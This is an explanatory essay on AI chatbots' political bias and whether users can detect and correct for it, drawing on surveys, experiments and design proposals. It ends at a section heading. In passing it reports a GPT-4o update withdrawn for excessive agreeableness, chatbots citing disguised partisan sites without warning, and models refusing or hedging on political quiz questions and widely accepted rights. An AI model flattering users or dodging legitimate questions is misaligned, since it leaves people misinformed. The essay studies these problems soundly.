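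Any user can ask a model to answer again more neutrally, then compare the two answers to quickly see what the first one omitted. Asking the model whether its answer was biased works less well. Grimmer told Fox Business that models could write more neutrally on request but couldn't assess bias the way the human judges could.

### How AI products get a reputation

Most people are more likely to learn a model's politics from what others say about it, as they did with their newspaper's, than by running a test or looking up survey scores. Brookings traces the public argument to Gemini's historically inaccurate images of America's Founding Fathers and others, after which conservatives accused Google of a "woke" agenda. President Trump later signed an executive order called "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which sought to limit agencies to buying models that are "truth-seeking" and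 ideologically neutral.

Users can also learn about an AI's leanings from what its owner does in public. In July 2025 an X user asked Grok to name the biggest threat to Western civilisation, and it answered "misinformation and disinformation". Elon Musk, Grok's owner, publicly apologised for the "idiotic response" and promised to fix it. The version he released the next day answered the same question with low birth rates. Few newspaper owners have changed an editorial line so openly, so anyone who followed the story learned something about who controls Grok's answers.

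But reputations based on ownership can mislead. Brookings found that Arya gave conservative answers to almost every quiz question, as its branding suggests. Truth Search, the chatbot of Trump's platform Truth Social, cited conservative outlets but still scored on the left. Grok had moved right on one quiz but scored on the left on the other. In 2025, a user who knew only Musk's politics might have adjusted Grok's answers to the left, even though most readers would have said the answers already leaned left.

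Press tests give people better evidence of how a model leans. In June 2026 *The Washington Post* put political questions to six leading models. The Decoder reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave the most skewed answers, while Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro presented both sides in 93% of cases. Readers had placed the same two companies at opposite ends a year earlier, which suggests that a reputation can stay roughly right after a company replaces its models. Reputations for smaller products seem less reliable, since even Arya leaned left more often than not in the *Post*'s test.

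Some published tests give users reason to distrust chatbots without showing which way to correct for their bias. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) covers a study in which the company Forum AI asked four chatbots more than 3,100 questions. The chatbots' election answers failed on "accuracy, bias, or source selection" 90% of the time. Someone who remembers only that number won't know whether to adjust left or right.

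### What the polls ask

The newest polls mostly record that kind of general distrust. In The Center Square's *Poll* (2026), taken in June, 57% of American voters said they trusted AI "not very much" or "not at all" to provide accurate and unbiased information. The question combines accuracy and bias, so a voter who worries only about invented facts gives the same answer as one who thinks chatbots favour Democrats.

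AP-NORC's *State of the Facts 2026* (2026), a July and August survey of 1,036 adults, found that 71% trust chatbots only a little or not at all for information about the government, compared with 51% for cable news. But the share who are not confident that AI information is reliable and factual fell from 64% in 2024 to 49%. Haner's *The Share of Americans Who Get News From AI Chatbots* (Pew Research Center, 2026) found that 57% of Americans who get news from chatbots say they come across inaccurate information at least sometimes.

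None of these questions is about which way chatbots lean. An older survey, Imagining the Digital Future's *Close encounters of the AI kind* (2025), at least asked 500 American users separately how satisfied they were with the fairness and accuracy of the models they had used. On fairness, 59% were satisfied, 18% were not and 23% didn't know. On accuracy, only 9% didn't know. Many users apparently had no opinion on whether their assistant was fair, so general distrust of AI is weak evidence that people know which way it leans.

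### Slant and accuracy

Perceived slant can mislead users when an accurate answer favours one party. Hall acknowledged to Harrison that users may think an incorrect answer is neutral, and that a correct one may not seem neutral to them. A user who discounts whatever sounds left-leaning will sometimes discount true answers. She may also trust an evasive answer too much. Hall recounts that in early 2024 someone asked Gemini whether Musk's memes or Hitler had harmed society more, and it replied that this was for each individual to decide.

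The researchers reply that they mostly asked about conflicts of values, such as the death penalty, which facts can't settle. Party loyalty doesn't easily explain the results either. The hostile media effect would lead Democrats to see a balanced answer as leaning right, yet many saw the models as leaning left.

This is a good defence of the survey, but it means the ratings don't help with an assistant's factual claims, such as those about how school vouchers affect test scores.

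### Noticing slant in one's own chat

The judges in the survey saw two answers and were asked about bias, whereas a user usually sees one answer and is reading it for some other purpose. Users may also get little practice at spotting political bias. In October 2026, only 8% of American adults said they were using chatbots for information about that year's elections, according to *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (Van Green, 2026).

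MRC Free Speech America (2026), a conservative campaign group, argues that users may not recognise the slant. It cites interviews from October 2025 in which chatbot users generally trusted chatbots and distrusted the news media. This is some evidence for the claim, but people can trust a source in general and still notice when it takes sides.

Optimists can answer that users don't need to spot the slant in each reply, any more than newspaper readers need to spot it in each editorial. The Polarization Research Lab publishes the survey's ratings on a dashboard, where users can look up a model's lean in advance. Users can also compare two assistants' answers to the same question.

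Some evidence suggests that people notice an AI's lean when they use it. *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (2026) describes experiments in which people checked headlines with chatbots that the researchers had designed to lean left or right. Most participants correctly perceived which way their bot leaned. However, a deliberate lean is probably easier to spot than the default slant of a commercial assistant, so this result may overstate how well users detect slant in commercial assistants.

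People who know which way bots lean may also use that knowledge to pick one that agrees with them. When participants in the headline experiments could choose, 88.8% of liberals picked the left-leaning bot and 64.2% of conservatives picked the right-leaning one. More encouragingly, Hall found that the Democrats, Republicans and independents who judged answers in the survey all gave their highest quality ratings to those without a slant. But they were grading single answers from unnamed models, not choosing an assistant to rely on.

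## The view that an AI lacks the cues people discount by

Optimists expect users to learn an assistant's lean from a dashboard, a press test or its reputation. Pessimists reply that few people will look for a lean unless something makes them suspect one. Newspaper readers get plenty of hints, because they see the columnist's name and often a photograph, and they know the employer's politics. Regular readers can usually guess which party the columnist votes for and which audience the columnist has to please.

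In Eagly, Wood and Chaiken's experiment, students judged a politician's speech partly by his background and his audience. An assistant has no career to look into, and its audience is the user. That audience can also be a source of bias, since users tend to trust agreeable chatbots more (Ghosh, Kashif and colleagues, *Beyond the Monolithic Interface*, 2026). The company's name is on the screen, but most users can't tell from it how the assistant will describe a tax proposal.

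Assistants also write like reference works. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) argues that an encyclopedic tone, frequent mentions of "studies" and the habit of presenting answers as summaries of existing perspectives all contribute to an illusion of neutrality. Ghosh and colleagues point out that users see only a single voice, not the many decisions by the developer that shaped it.

Missing cues would do little harm if they made people cautious. In the newspaper example, a cautious reader who was unsure which way the columnist leaned gave the columnist's forecast less weight than a reader who ignored bias did. Someone reading a source with no visible politics should be similarly cautious. Pessimists fear that users instead ignore bias, because they take the lack of an obvious side as evidence that there isn't one.

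### The machine heuristic

In 2008, the communication researcher S. Shyam Sundar called this assumption the machine heuristic, a mental shortcut by which people assume that if a machine chose a news story, the choice must be "objective in its selection and free from ideological bias". *The Effects of AI Attribution, Source Priming, and Story Topic Polarization* (Waddell, 2025) traces the idea to an experiment that Sundar and Clifford Nass published in 2001. Readers rated news as higher in quality when they believed that a computer, rather than a human editor, had selected it, but they didn't find it more credible.

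So the original evidence was about quality rather than neutrality, and about a computer that picked stories rather than one that wrote them. *Machine heuristic*, which develops a questionnaire to measure the shortcut, also starts from a broader, long-standing assumption that machines perform better than people. Believing that an AI performs well affects discounting differently from believing that it is neutral. A user who thinks that ChatGPT knows more than any columnist could still think that it leans left, and correct for that. If she believes that it has no political lean, she has no reason to correct for one.

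### Decisions people don't like

Some of the best evidence that people see machines as impartial comes from decisions that go against those people. Choi and Chao (2024), in *For Me or Against Me?*, ran six experiments with 2,794 people. In one, students imagined being an intern in a dispute with another intern over credit for a project and an offer to return to the company. Some read that a human resources manager with ten years' experience would settle the dispute, and others read that an AI system trained on ten years of personnel data would.

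Students who lost the dispute rated the AI 0.72 points fairer than the manager on a seven-point scale, although the decision was the same. Students who won rated the two about equally. American adults who imagined losing a bonus also rated the AI fairer, by 0.53 points.

Choi and Chao then had students do a real task, clicking on dots as they appeared on a screen. Every student was told that the practice round had gone badly and that they needed to do five more rounds. Students who thought an AI had judged them considered the judge fairer than did students who thought a research assistant had. In Choi and Chao's analysis, the AI's apparent lack of emotion helped explain this difference, but its apparent objectivity did not.

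This makes the result less worrying than it first looks. A manager can dislike an employee, and people are probably right to think that an AI system holds no grudges. But an assistant's training data can still make it lean left or right on school vouchers. The pessimists assume that people who see AI as an unemotional judge will also see it that way when it explains politics, and none of these experiments tested that.

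In Study 5, the last experiment, Choi and Chao tested whether the advantage survives a reminder that AI can be biased. All 1,092 participants imagined losing a bonus. One group read that a manager had made the decision. Two other groups read that an AI had, and one of these also read a paragraph explaining that algorithms trained on managers' past decisions can copy their biases. Without this warning, the AI was seen as significantly fairer than the manager. With it, Choi and Chao found no significant difference between the two, and they concluded that highlighting bias can reduce the AI's advantage.

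The published numbers support a weaker conclusion. The manager was 0.15 points below the average of all three groups, the AI was 0.14 above it and the AI with a warning was 0.01 above it. The warning therefore removed 0.13 of the AI's 0.29-point lead over the manager, a bit less than half. Choi and Chao report no direct test of that 0.13-point drop, and with their margins of error it could easily be chance. They acknowledge that some of the AI's advantage may remain after a warning.

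### News under a machine's byline

If people applied the machine heuristic to news, they would see less bias in an article credited to an algorithm. Waddell tested this with 820 Americans in July 2023. They read an article about the weather or the stock market, bylined either "Automated Insights, algorithm reporter" or "Blake Campbell, reporter". Some versions gave only figures, while others added a contestable claim, such as that President Biden's policies had caused the market's rise.

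Readers rated the article's bias at 3.11 out of 7 under the algorithm's name and 3.22 under the human's, a difference well within chance. They trusted the article slightly less under the algorithm's name (4.69 compared with 4.96). Waddell also asked whether a story written by an algorithm must be objective and free of bias. Average agreement was 2.89 out of 7, so readers tended to reject this heuristic when asked about it directly. They might still use it without noticing, but then the algorithm's byline should have lowered their ratings of bias, and it didn't measurably do so.

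The study also casts doubt on how much people use human cues. Unless Waddell pointed out the author beforehand, no more than 53% of readers with either byline could correctly say afterwards whether a human or an algorithm had written the article. A famous columnist is harder to overlook than Blake Campbell, but readers of ordinary news may often make no allowance for the author's bias because they never noticed who the author was.

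Other experiments disagree about whether an AI label helps or hurts:

- Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, cite earlier work in which partisan Republicans saw less bias in news and fact-checks that they believed came from AI.
- Jung, Piercy and Spence (2026), in *Normalizing AI*, showed 233 people a short factual claim from either a human journalist or an AI news bot. Overall, the label made no significant difference to perceived bias, objectivity or accuracy.
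- *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* found that such labels make people doubt headlines even when they are true or a human wrote them, because readers assume that AI did all the work.
- *Trusting the AI rather than the expert?* found that people making sports assessments felt more confident after reading information with an AI label than with an expert label.

*Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* suggests that people may be more willing to rely on AI for questions that look technical, such as sports results, than for moral or emotional ones. Their willingness probably also depends on the human alternative. Republicans who expect journalists to lean left, for example, could see an AI as an improvement without thinking it neutral.

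Jung and colleagues found that people who endorsed the machine heuristic saw less bias and more objectivity. But this was broadly true whether the source was the AI or the journalist, and the two sources differed only in a later analysis of the people who endorsed the heuristic most strongly. The questionnaire may partly measure how trusting a person is in general.

These results count against the idea that people automatically see machines as neutral, but the pessimists could still be right. Readers don't know Blake Campbell's party either. If they treat an AI like an unknown reporter, they will still discount it less than a columnist they know is partisan. The byline experiments didn't test this directly by attributing the same slanted text to an assistant and to such a columnist.

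### Whether seeming neutral makes an AI persuasive

Even if some users think an assistant is neutral, this belief may not be what changes their minds. *Can ChatGPT Change Your Mind?* (Goel, 2025) describes a test of this. The study, *Artificial Influence?*, recruited 1,690 Americans who each held at least one false or unsupported belief, such as that the 2020 presidential election involved widespread fraud. Participants discussed the belief with ChatGPT for up to five rounds. Goel and colleagues told some that they were talking to ChatGPT, others that they were talking to an expert, and the rest that they were talking to another survey respondent who disagreed with them.

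The conversations made people less certain of their beliefs, and 29% switched to the accurate alternative. ChatGPT was no more persuasive under its own name than when participants thought it was another respondent, and it was most persuasive when they thought it was an expert. Goel and colleagues also found no sign that ChatGPT was more persuasive among people who saw AI as objective or knowledgeable.

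The study of health conspiracies by Ballot and colleagues seems to suggest the opposite. They recruited 554 British and American participants with negative attitudes toward COVID-19 vaccines. Two groups debated a COVID-19 conspiracy theory with the same chatbot, but one group knew it was an AI and the other believed it was a student, a journalist or a trainee social worker. Among those who knew it was an AI, participants who expressed more trust in AI tended to see the chatbot as more neutral (a correlation of 0.51) and to change their beliefs more (0.33).

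This correlation is weak evidence that perceived neutrality persuades people. Participants answered the questions after the debate, so those the chatbot had convinced may have rated it more favorably because it convinced them. The questions make this more likely, since one asked whether AI is better than humans at discussing the participant's beliefs. Someone an AI has just persuaded has an obvious reason to say yes. How firmly people held their conspiracy theory could also explain the correlation, because those who held it loosely might be both easier to persuade and less inclined to accuse the other side of bias.

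The lack of a correlation in *Artificial Influence?* isn't decisive either. People who think AI is objective might use it often and have already heard its best arguments against their beliefs. Hearing more from it would then change their minds less, which could hide a real effect of trust. To settle the question, researchers have to change how neutral the AI seems to a randomly chosen group and see whether it persuades that group more or less.

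Randomly varying the label partly tests this. Ballot and colleagues found that participants lost about 13 percentage points of confidence in the conspiracy theory when they thought they were debating a human, and about 7 points when they knew it was an AI. Participants also rated the AI as less neutral, the reverse of what the machine heuristic predicts. However, the label changes more than perceived neutrality, because people may also expect a journalist to understand them better or care more about the answer. The researchers also excluded 87 people who doubted that their partner was human, so those who remained in the human-label group may have been more credulous. A similar experiment, *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, found no difference between a chatbot presented as an AI and one presented as an expert.

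People's own explanations suggest that an AI persuades them mostly through its facts and arguments. In *Just the Facts* (2026), participants who had changed their minds about a conspiracy theory after talking to an AI overwhelmingly credited its facts, evidence and logic, and far fewer mentioned its trustworthiness or expertise. Those who hadn't changed their minds sometimes complained that it lacked objectivity. These explanations also came after the conversation, and people don't always know what persuaded them. But they fit the experiments in which the label made little difference.

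If they are right, the pessimists should worry less about users placing special trust in machines and more about which points an assistant selects. A one-sided set of accurate points could persuade even users who doubt the assistant's neutrality, and a fluent, well-organised answer gives them little reason to wonder what is missing.

### How an affiliation disappears

Assistants can also remove cues that other sources had, which matters most with partisan websites that pose as local newspapers. In an audit published in September 2026, NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, asked seven chatbots election questions involving six left-leaning and six right-leaning sites of this kind. Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026) reports that 48.2% of the 168 answers cited at least one of these sites, and that only one answer identified a cited site as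 partisan.

That works out at 81 answers, of which 80 gave no warning. In 13 answers, a partisan site was the only source that the text named. The rates ranged from 70.8% for ChatGPT to 29.2% for Grok, with Claude at 50% and Gemini at 41.7%, but each chatbot gave only 24 answers, so the ranking isn't very reliable. Because NewsGuard built the questions around these sites, the 48.2% also can't be read as the share of all election answers that cite them. The absence of warnings is more informative, since it was nearly universal across the chatbots. (NewsGuard has a commercial interest here, as it sells a browser extension that shows its ratings inside chatbots.)

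Two of the Alaska sites show what information the user loses. *The Alaska Independent* belongs to American Independent Media, and *The Alaska Navigator* belongs to One Nation, a Republican-aligned group. A voter who knew this could read the *Navigator*'s praise of a Republican candidate as she would a campaign leaflet. But the chatbot gives her only the claim and the site's name, which suggests an ordinary local paper, so the answer looks well sourced and she doesn't know enough to discount it.

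The sites are designed to fool human readers too, so the chatbots aren't solely to blame. But a reader who visits such a site can sometimes work out what it is. *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates* (Huo, 2026) reports an example that NPR found in October 2026. NPR asked ChatGPT which House candidates in a Michigan district cared about affordability, and ChatGPT put the Democrat, Sean McCann, first and cited the *Kalamazoo Beacon*. The *Beacon* had published 16 stories, all about McCann, according to Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Cited Sites Posing as Local News, NPR Finds* (2026).

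Anyone who scrolled through the *Beacon* would find it odd that a newspaper covering south-west Michigan had written about only one man. They could notice this without knowing who ran the site, which NPR couldn't find out. A chatbot's answer removes this clue, because the user sees one citation instead of 16 headlines. ChatGPT cited the network that includes the *Beacon* in 19 responses, about half of those in NPR's test. Huo reports that Google's products avoided promoting the sites, so a chatbot doesn't have to repeat them.

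This is a stronger argument for the pessimists than the machine heuristic, because it doesn't depend on what people believe about machines. A user who thinks ChatGPT leans left and corrects for it still can't correct for the *Alaska Navigator* if she has never heard of One Nation. Clicking the link would sometimes help, but a user who has to investigate every citation loses much of the benefit of asking an assistant.

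### Distrust of the company

Polls show that distrust of AI in general is common. One reply to the pessimists is that many people already distrust AI companies, so they will be wary even without cues such as a face or a party. But people can distrust a company and still believe its chatbot's answers, and even those who doubt the answers may not know which way to correct them.

Sometimes a company's interests suggest which way its AI may be biased. A user who asks ChatGPT whether governments should regulate AI developers more strictly can reason that its maker, OpenAI, may gain from one answer, much as an investor can with an analyst whose bank sells the shares. Her distrust of OpenAI is much less useful if she asks about school vouchers. She may dislike how the company handles personal data or worry about jobs, but she can't infer from either whether ChatGPT favours vouchers, so she can only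 give its answer less weight, whether it is right or wrong.

Waddell's readers trusted the algorithm's article slightly less but didn't see any more bias in it. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) found that people who knew an AI had written a message were about as persuaded as people who thought a human had written it or who saw no label.

In the study by Ballot and colleagues, the AI label reduced the chatbot's influence, but the chatbot was arguing against false beliefs, so the label left people further from the truth. It's hard to say what kind of discounting this was. Some participants may have distrusted AI on every subject. Others, given their views on vaccines, may have expected the chatbot to side with the health authorities and corrected for that.

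Distrust does reduce an AI's influence when users think it favours a political party. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026), short messages implying that ChatGPT favoured the opposing party reduced its success at correcting people's beliefs by 28%. The messages gave users the kind of cue that a columnist's readers already have, and users discounted what the model said even though the researchers had instructed it to remain truthful.

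## The view that the assistant should change, not the user

People who discount a truthful assistant can miss accurate information, and discounting more carefully takes knowledge that most users don't have. Some researchers and companies think users shouldn't have to do this work, but they disagree about what developers should build. Some want assistants that treat each side evenly unless the user asks for something else. Others want assistants that openly take a side the user chooses, so that people can read them the way they read a columnist.

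### Even-handed by default

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) argues that a model that argues more persuasively for one side, or won't engage with the other, doesn't respect users' independence or help them form their own judgments. Anthropic wants Claude to keep its political opinions to itself unless someone asks, and to prefer neutral terms to loaded ones. If a user asks for the best case for a view, people who hold that view should recognise it as their own.

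Anthropic pursues this through its system prompt and through training that rewards certain traits, one of which is answering in a way that nobody could identify as conservative or liberal. Readers need to be able to identify a columnist's politics to discount the columnist's bias. If the training removes Claude's lean, users have nothing to correct for, but if it removes only the signs of a lean, the bias remains and users can no longer tell which way to correct.

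Anthropic tested six models with 1,350 pairs of requests, each pair covering one topic from opposing political perspectives. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded whether each model helped equally with both. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 95%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 97%, Grok 4 96%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%. OpenAI's GPT-5 agreed with the even-handedness grades 92% of the time, which partly addresses the concern that Anthropic used its own model as the judge.

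A bigger limitation is that the test mostly covers requests that already come from one side. American readers rated Grok the most left-leaning of the major models available by late summer 2025, yet Grok 4 did very well here. Both results could be right. A model can write equally good essays for either party on request and still favour one when a user asks an open question, which is when she most needs it to be fair. (Anthropic also lets companies that build on Claude configure other values, so their users can't assume that the default applies.)

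Anthropic acknowledges that there is no agreed definition of political bias. Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, proposed a definition of neutrality that doesn't require anyone to locate the political centre. It starts with every answer a model could give to a question and how much people on each side of the issue would approve of each. It excludes any answer if another would please one side more without pleasing the other less. Of those that remain, the neutral answer is the one that both sides approve of equally.

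To test this, the researchers took 200 Reddit questions on 20 issues, and 7,434 Americans rated the answers without knowing which model wrote them. GPT-5.4 also wrote one-sided answers and balanced answers with a short paragraph for each side. The table shows average approval on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Answer | Approval from the conservative side | Approval from the liberal side |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, default | 0.60 | 0.72 |
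| Grok 4.1, default | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| GPT-5.4, arguing the conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| GPT-5.4, arguing the liberal side | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| GPT-5.4, balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 |

Grok's default answers show why equal approval isn't enough. The two sides rated them almost identically, but both preferred the balanced answers. Each side gave the balanced answers only about 8% less approval than answers that argued its own case. The gap was much larger on some issues, reaching 26% among conservatives on abortion. One participant objected to a balanced answer on school vouchers because "There are not two sides of this coin".

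This is good evidence that most people would tolerate a balanced assistant, but weaker evidence that they would no longer need to discount its answers, because people can approve of an answer without noticing what it omits. A balanced account of the policing scheme could give each side a fair paragraph and still omit the districts where crime didn't fall. Stray and colleagues also chose disputes about values rather than facts, so the ratings can't show whether balance makes factual answers more accurate.

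### The objection that neutrality is impossible

Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025), in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, argue that no assistant could be completely neutral. Neutrality itself favours some values, such as tolerance and civility. The political centre is also a position, so moving there means taking a side against both ends. Staying out of a dispute isn't neutral either, because it tends to favour whoever is already stronger. Complete neutrality is also technically difficult, because people with their own biases produce the training data and rate the answers. And because a model's output varies, it could be neutral on average and still slanted in a particular chat.

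The philosopher John Rawls distinguished neutral procedures and aims from neutral effects, and *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) applies his distinction to AI. Rawls thought neutral effects were impossible because institutions such as schools inevitably make society more favorable to some views than others. An assistant has the same problem. It can give equal space to both sides of a gun bill and still move more readers toward one of them, perhaps because that side's case is easier to explain in a paragraph.

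These arguments against perfect neutrality are convincing, but a user doesn't need perfection. If developers halve an assistant's bias, a user who doesn't discount it will be misled less. Fisher and colleagues accept this, borrowing the philosopher Joseph Raz's remark that neutrality "can be a matter of degree", and describe eight ways to approximate it.

| Approach | What it involves | A main drawback |
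|---|---|---|
| Refusal | The assistant declines to answer | The user learns nothing, and refusing only one side's requests is itself biased |
| Avoidance | It gives related facts without answering directly | A fact can look like an endorsement |
| Reasonable pluralism | It presents every reasonable view | Someone must decide which views are reasonable |
| Output transparency | It labels a biased answer as biased | The answer may still influence the user |
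| Uniform neutrality | It treats all users and similar topics alike | It may be biased in the same way for everyone |
| Reflective neutrality | It mirrors the user's own bias | It may reinforce what she already thinks |
| System transparency | The developer documents how the model leans | The lean remains |
| Neutrality through diversity | Users can choose among models with different leans | Users must know the leans and may get contradictory answers |

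Only the first three make individual answers less partisan. Labels, documentation and a varied market give users better information but still leave the discounting to them. Mirroring is hard to defend as neutrality. Like a disciple who repeats whatever an expert says, an assistant that always adopts the user's view gives her no reason to be more confident in it.

Reasonable pluralism comes closest to what Anthropic wants, but deciding where to apply it is difficult. Fisher and colleagues thought a model should simply answer when asked for its opinion on statements based on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. When they asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, it presented several viewpoints 69% of the time and avoided the question 17% of the time. These shares are rough because an automated classifier sorted the answers, and it agreed with human checks on only 75% of a small sample. They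 still illustrate how a rule against taking sides can make a widely accepted right look more contested than it is.

People disagree about what counts as neutral, which is another reason to let users choose. According to Jewish World Review's *AI politically biased*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in 2023 that the company would try to make ChatGPT's default as neutral as possible, but he thought the solution was personalisation because "neutral" means different things to different people.

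### Choosing a side openly

Andrew Hall agrees that assistants should sometimes take the user's side, but wants the user to choose that knowingly. In *Don’t Let AI Choose Your Politics For You*, he imagines a user asking an AI what to think about restricting gender-affirming medical care for minors. The model infers from past chats that the user strongly supports transgender rights, and gives the best argument against restrictions. The answer feels right to the user, who never hears about evidence that some treatments may be harmful or about the stricter guidelines in several European countries. Those facts might not change the user's mind, but they would help in a discussion with someone who disagrees.

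Hall objects to this quiet personalisation mainly because a model can't reliably tell what a person wants from a political answer. People may be angry, undecided or just testing the model, and a model that guesses what they want to hear will drift toward agreeing with them. In April 2025, OpenAI had to withdraw an update to GPT-4o because it had made the model too agreeable. Hall also expects people to become suspicious once they discover that an assistant has been secretly guessing their politics. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026), which tested six assistants in 7,500 simulated conversations, found that their political biases depend on the user.

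Hall would make political perspective "something users declare, not something the model guesses". He built a web app that first gives a neutral answer and then offers a menu of perspectives, including libertarian and MAGA. He also sketched three ways to build such a choice into a commercial chatbot:

- The assistant answers, then invites the user to see the question from a named political perspective. This is the least intrusive version, but users may rarely accept the invitation.
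- It shows answers from different perspectives side by side. Users can't miss the disagreement, but they have more to read, and someone has to choose which perspectives to show.
- The user picks a perspective before asking anything political. The choice is very clear, but it's a nuisance when most chats aren't about politics, and people may forget what they picked.

A declared perspective gives the user the cue that most assistants lack. Two people who choose the same libertarian persona could also compare notes on how it leans, which they couldn't do if the assistant had silently adjusted to each of them. But the label helps only if the persona represents libertarians fairly. Hall's own personas came from short instructions and reading lists that he developed with Claude's help. For commercial products, he suggests that companies invite political groups to write the personas, open a marketplace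 to outside authors, or base each persona on the published texts and speeches of a well-known politician. (Hall discloses consulting income from Meta, which makes AI assistants, and from the investment firm a16z crypto.)

### Several voices at once

Ghosh and colleagues would go further. Their 2026 research agenda proposes replacing the single voice with several personas that answer at the same time. Their mock-up has a Skeptic, an Optimist, a Fact Checker and a Philosopher, and the user can change how many personas there are and how much they differ. Users then have to work out which of the competing answers is better, instead of receiving a single polished one. They cite studies in which students who used chatbots that asked probing questions reflected more and did better work, although each of those chatbots had only one persona.

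They list eight design decisions, including the number of personas and who chooses them. The most important one for discounting is how the interface labels each voice. A user who sees the label "conservative" knows which way to correct, while one who sees "Skeptic" knows only that the persona will raise objections. The number of personas also matters because people can follow only so many voices. The role-playing games that inspired the proposal typically use three to five.

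More personas don't guarantee more independent evidence, because they usually run on the same model and may all repeat the same factual error. Ghosh and colleagues cite an experiment in which a group of AI agents shifted people's opinions more than a single agent did, and warn that a company could use apparently diverse personas to steer users toward one conclusion.

They also worry that users will learn to anticipate a persona's objections and discount them. Some of that discounting would be sensible. A newspaper's endorsements occasionally surprise its readers, but a Skeptic with strict instructions to argue one side always objects, so users learn nothing from its verdict, though its facts and reasons may still be useful.

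Ghosh and colleagues reviewed existing research and did not test their design on users. They say researchers know very little about how people use such systems over time. Stray and colleagues think a source that everyone trusts is better than several that hostile groups trust separately, which is a reason to be cautious about dividing users among rival voices. But they don't want every AI to be neutral, and they accept that there are good arguments for having some that campaign for a cause.

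### Chatbots sold with a declared politics

A few companies already sell chatbots with a political identity. Brookings compared two of them, Gab's Arya and Truth Social's Truth Search, with ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and Llama. It used the Political Compass Test, which has 62 statements about economic and social issues, and a 16-question quiz from the Pew Research Center that sorts people into political types.

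Arya was the most conservative chatbot on the Political Compass, and the Pew quiz put it in its most right-wing group, "faith and flag conservative". Rating the parties out of 100 for the Pew quiz, Arya gave Democrats 20 and Republicans 70, while nearly all the others gave each party 50 or didn't answer. The mainstream chatbots generally leaned left when they answered, but Gemini consistently refused and Claude Sonnet 4.5 often did.

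Truth Search, which runs on the AI search engine Perplexity, was conservative mainly in its citations. It cited the same handful of conservative outlets for every question, and many of the articles had little to do with the question. Its answers still put it in Pew's "outsider left" group.

Even Arya's politics may depend on how people use it. Gab says it built Arya "with Christian values and conservative principles". But in *The Washington Post*'s test, Arya gave left-leaning arguments twelve times as often as right-leaning ones, according to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*. The two tests took place months apart, so Gab may have changed the model in between. Or fine-tuning a model to pick conservative answers in a quiz may not change how it explains an issue. Either way, users can't rely on a chatbot's declared politics until someone has tested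 how it leans.

Brookings opposes building more conservative chatbots to balance the mainstream ones, because it expects this to further divide an already polarised public. It would rather developers reduce bias and agree on a shared way to measure it.

### How people respond to partisan assistants

Lai and colleagues (2025) made the most direct comparison of neutral and partisan assistants in *Biased AI Improves Human Decision-Making But Reduces Trust*. They suspected that neutral assistants encourage automation bias, which is accepting a machine's output without thinking it through. In randomised trials, 2,500 people evaluated information with help from versions of GPT-4o set up with different political leanings. People with a partisan assistant performed better than those with a neutral one, engaged more and showed less bias in their evaluations. The benefits were larger when they encountered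 opposing views.

Compared with these results, participants gave the partisan assistants too little credit and the neutral ones too much. This is a problem for judging even-handedness by approval, because people may approve of a neutral assistant partly because they overrate it. However, the trials don't show that participants corrected for a partisan assistant's lean. They may have done better because a one-sided assistant made them think harder, which would help even someone who didn't know how far it leaned.

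Lai and colleagues also gave some participants two assistants, one biased to each side of the participant's view. A moderate liberal, for example, might work with one assistant further to the left and another on the right. This closed the gap between how well the assistants seemed to help and how well people actually did. It's the best evidence so far for showing opposing voices together, which Hall and also Ghosh and colleagues suggest, but the assistants differed in political leaning rather than in roles such as Skeptic and Optimist.

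If opposing views bring the largest benefits, letting people choose their bot could lose much of that benefit. In the main experiments, most liberals and most conservatives chose the bot on their own side. Hall recognises the risk of echo chambers and cites research suggesting that people prefer chatbots that share their politics, even though these leave them less informed. His own survey found that Democrats and Republicans both liked neutral answers best, so he thinks people may be torn between what they want on reflection and what they enjoy in the moment.

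Those headline experiments, reported in *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information*, also tested what happens when an openly partisan bot is wrong. The 705 participants saw examples of the news outlets each bot relied on, and coloured badges marked its sources as left- or right-leaning. In the first experiment, trust in a true headline rose by an average of 0.93 points on a five-point scale when a bot correctly called it true, and fell by 0.96 points when a bot wrongly called it false. How far participants thought the bot's politics were from their own made little difference.

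So most people noticed the lean but barely discounted for it. This was partly reasonable, because the bots labelled between 80% and 91% of headlines correctly and had to consult fact-checkers where possible. The experiments also had no neutral bot, so the visible lean could have reduced trust in both bots by the same amount. Still, the results are a reason not to assume that people who can see an AI's politics will treat it as they would a partisan columnist.

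Developers could make partisan assistants less predictable by letting them break with their party. In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*, Kim, Seckin and colleagues (2026) tried this by having 1,983 American Democrats and Republicans each discuss an issue with a chatbot that presented itself as a supporter of one party and either agreed or disagreed with them. The comparison group's chatbot supported their own party and agreed with them, which is roughly what people get if they choose a like-minded persona.

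Relative to that group, talking with an agreeable chatbot from the other party narrowed the gap between people's feelings toward the two parties by about 11% of its original size. A chatbot from their own party that disagreed with them narrowed it by about 7%, mostly by cooling their feelings toward their own side. Neither chatbot changed people's opinions on the issue itself, and the changes in feeling had disappeared when the researchers asked again at least four weeks later.

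Even the temporary change is a little worrying. The researchers assigned the chatbot's party and opinion at random, so a "Republican" chatbot that agreed with a Democrat was no evidence of what real Republicans think. Participants still came to believe that the other party's supporters were closer to their own position. Users of a persona menu could make the same mistake and judge a political movement by a character that a company wrote. They may also avoid the personas that would challenge them, since participants found conversations that defied their expectations less satisfying.

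## Whether an AI has one lean that a user could correct for

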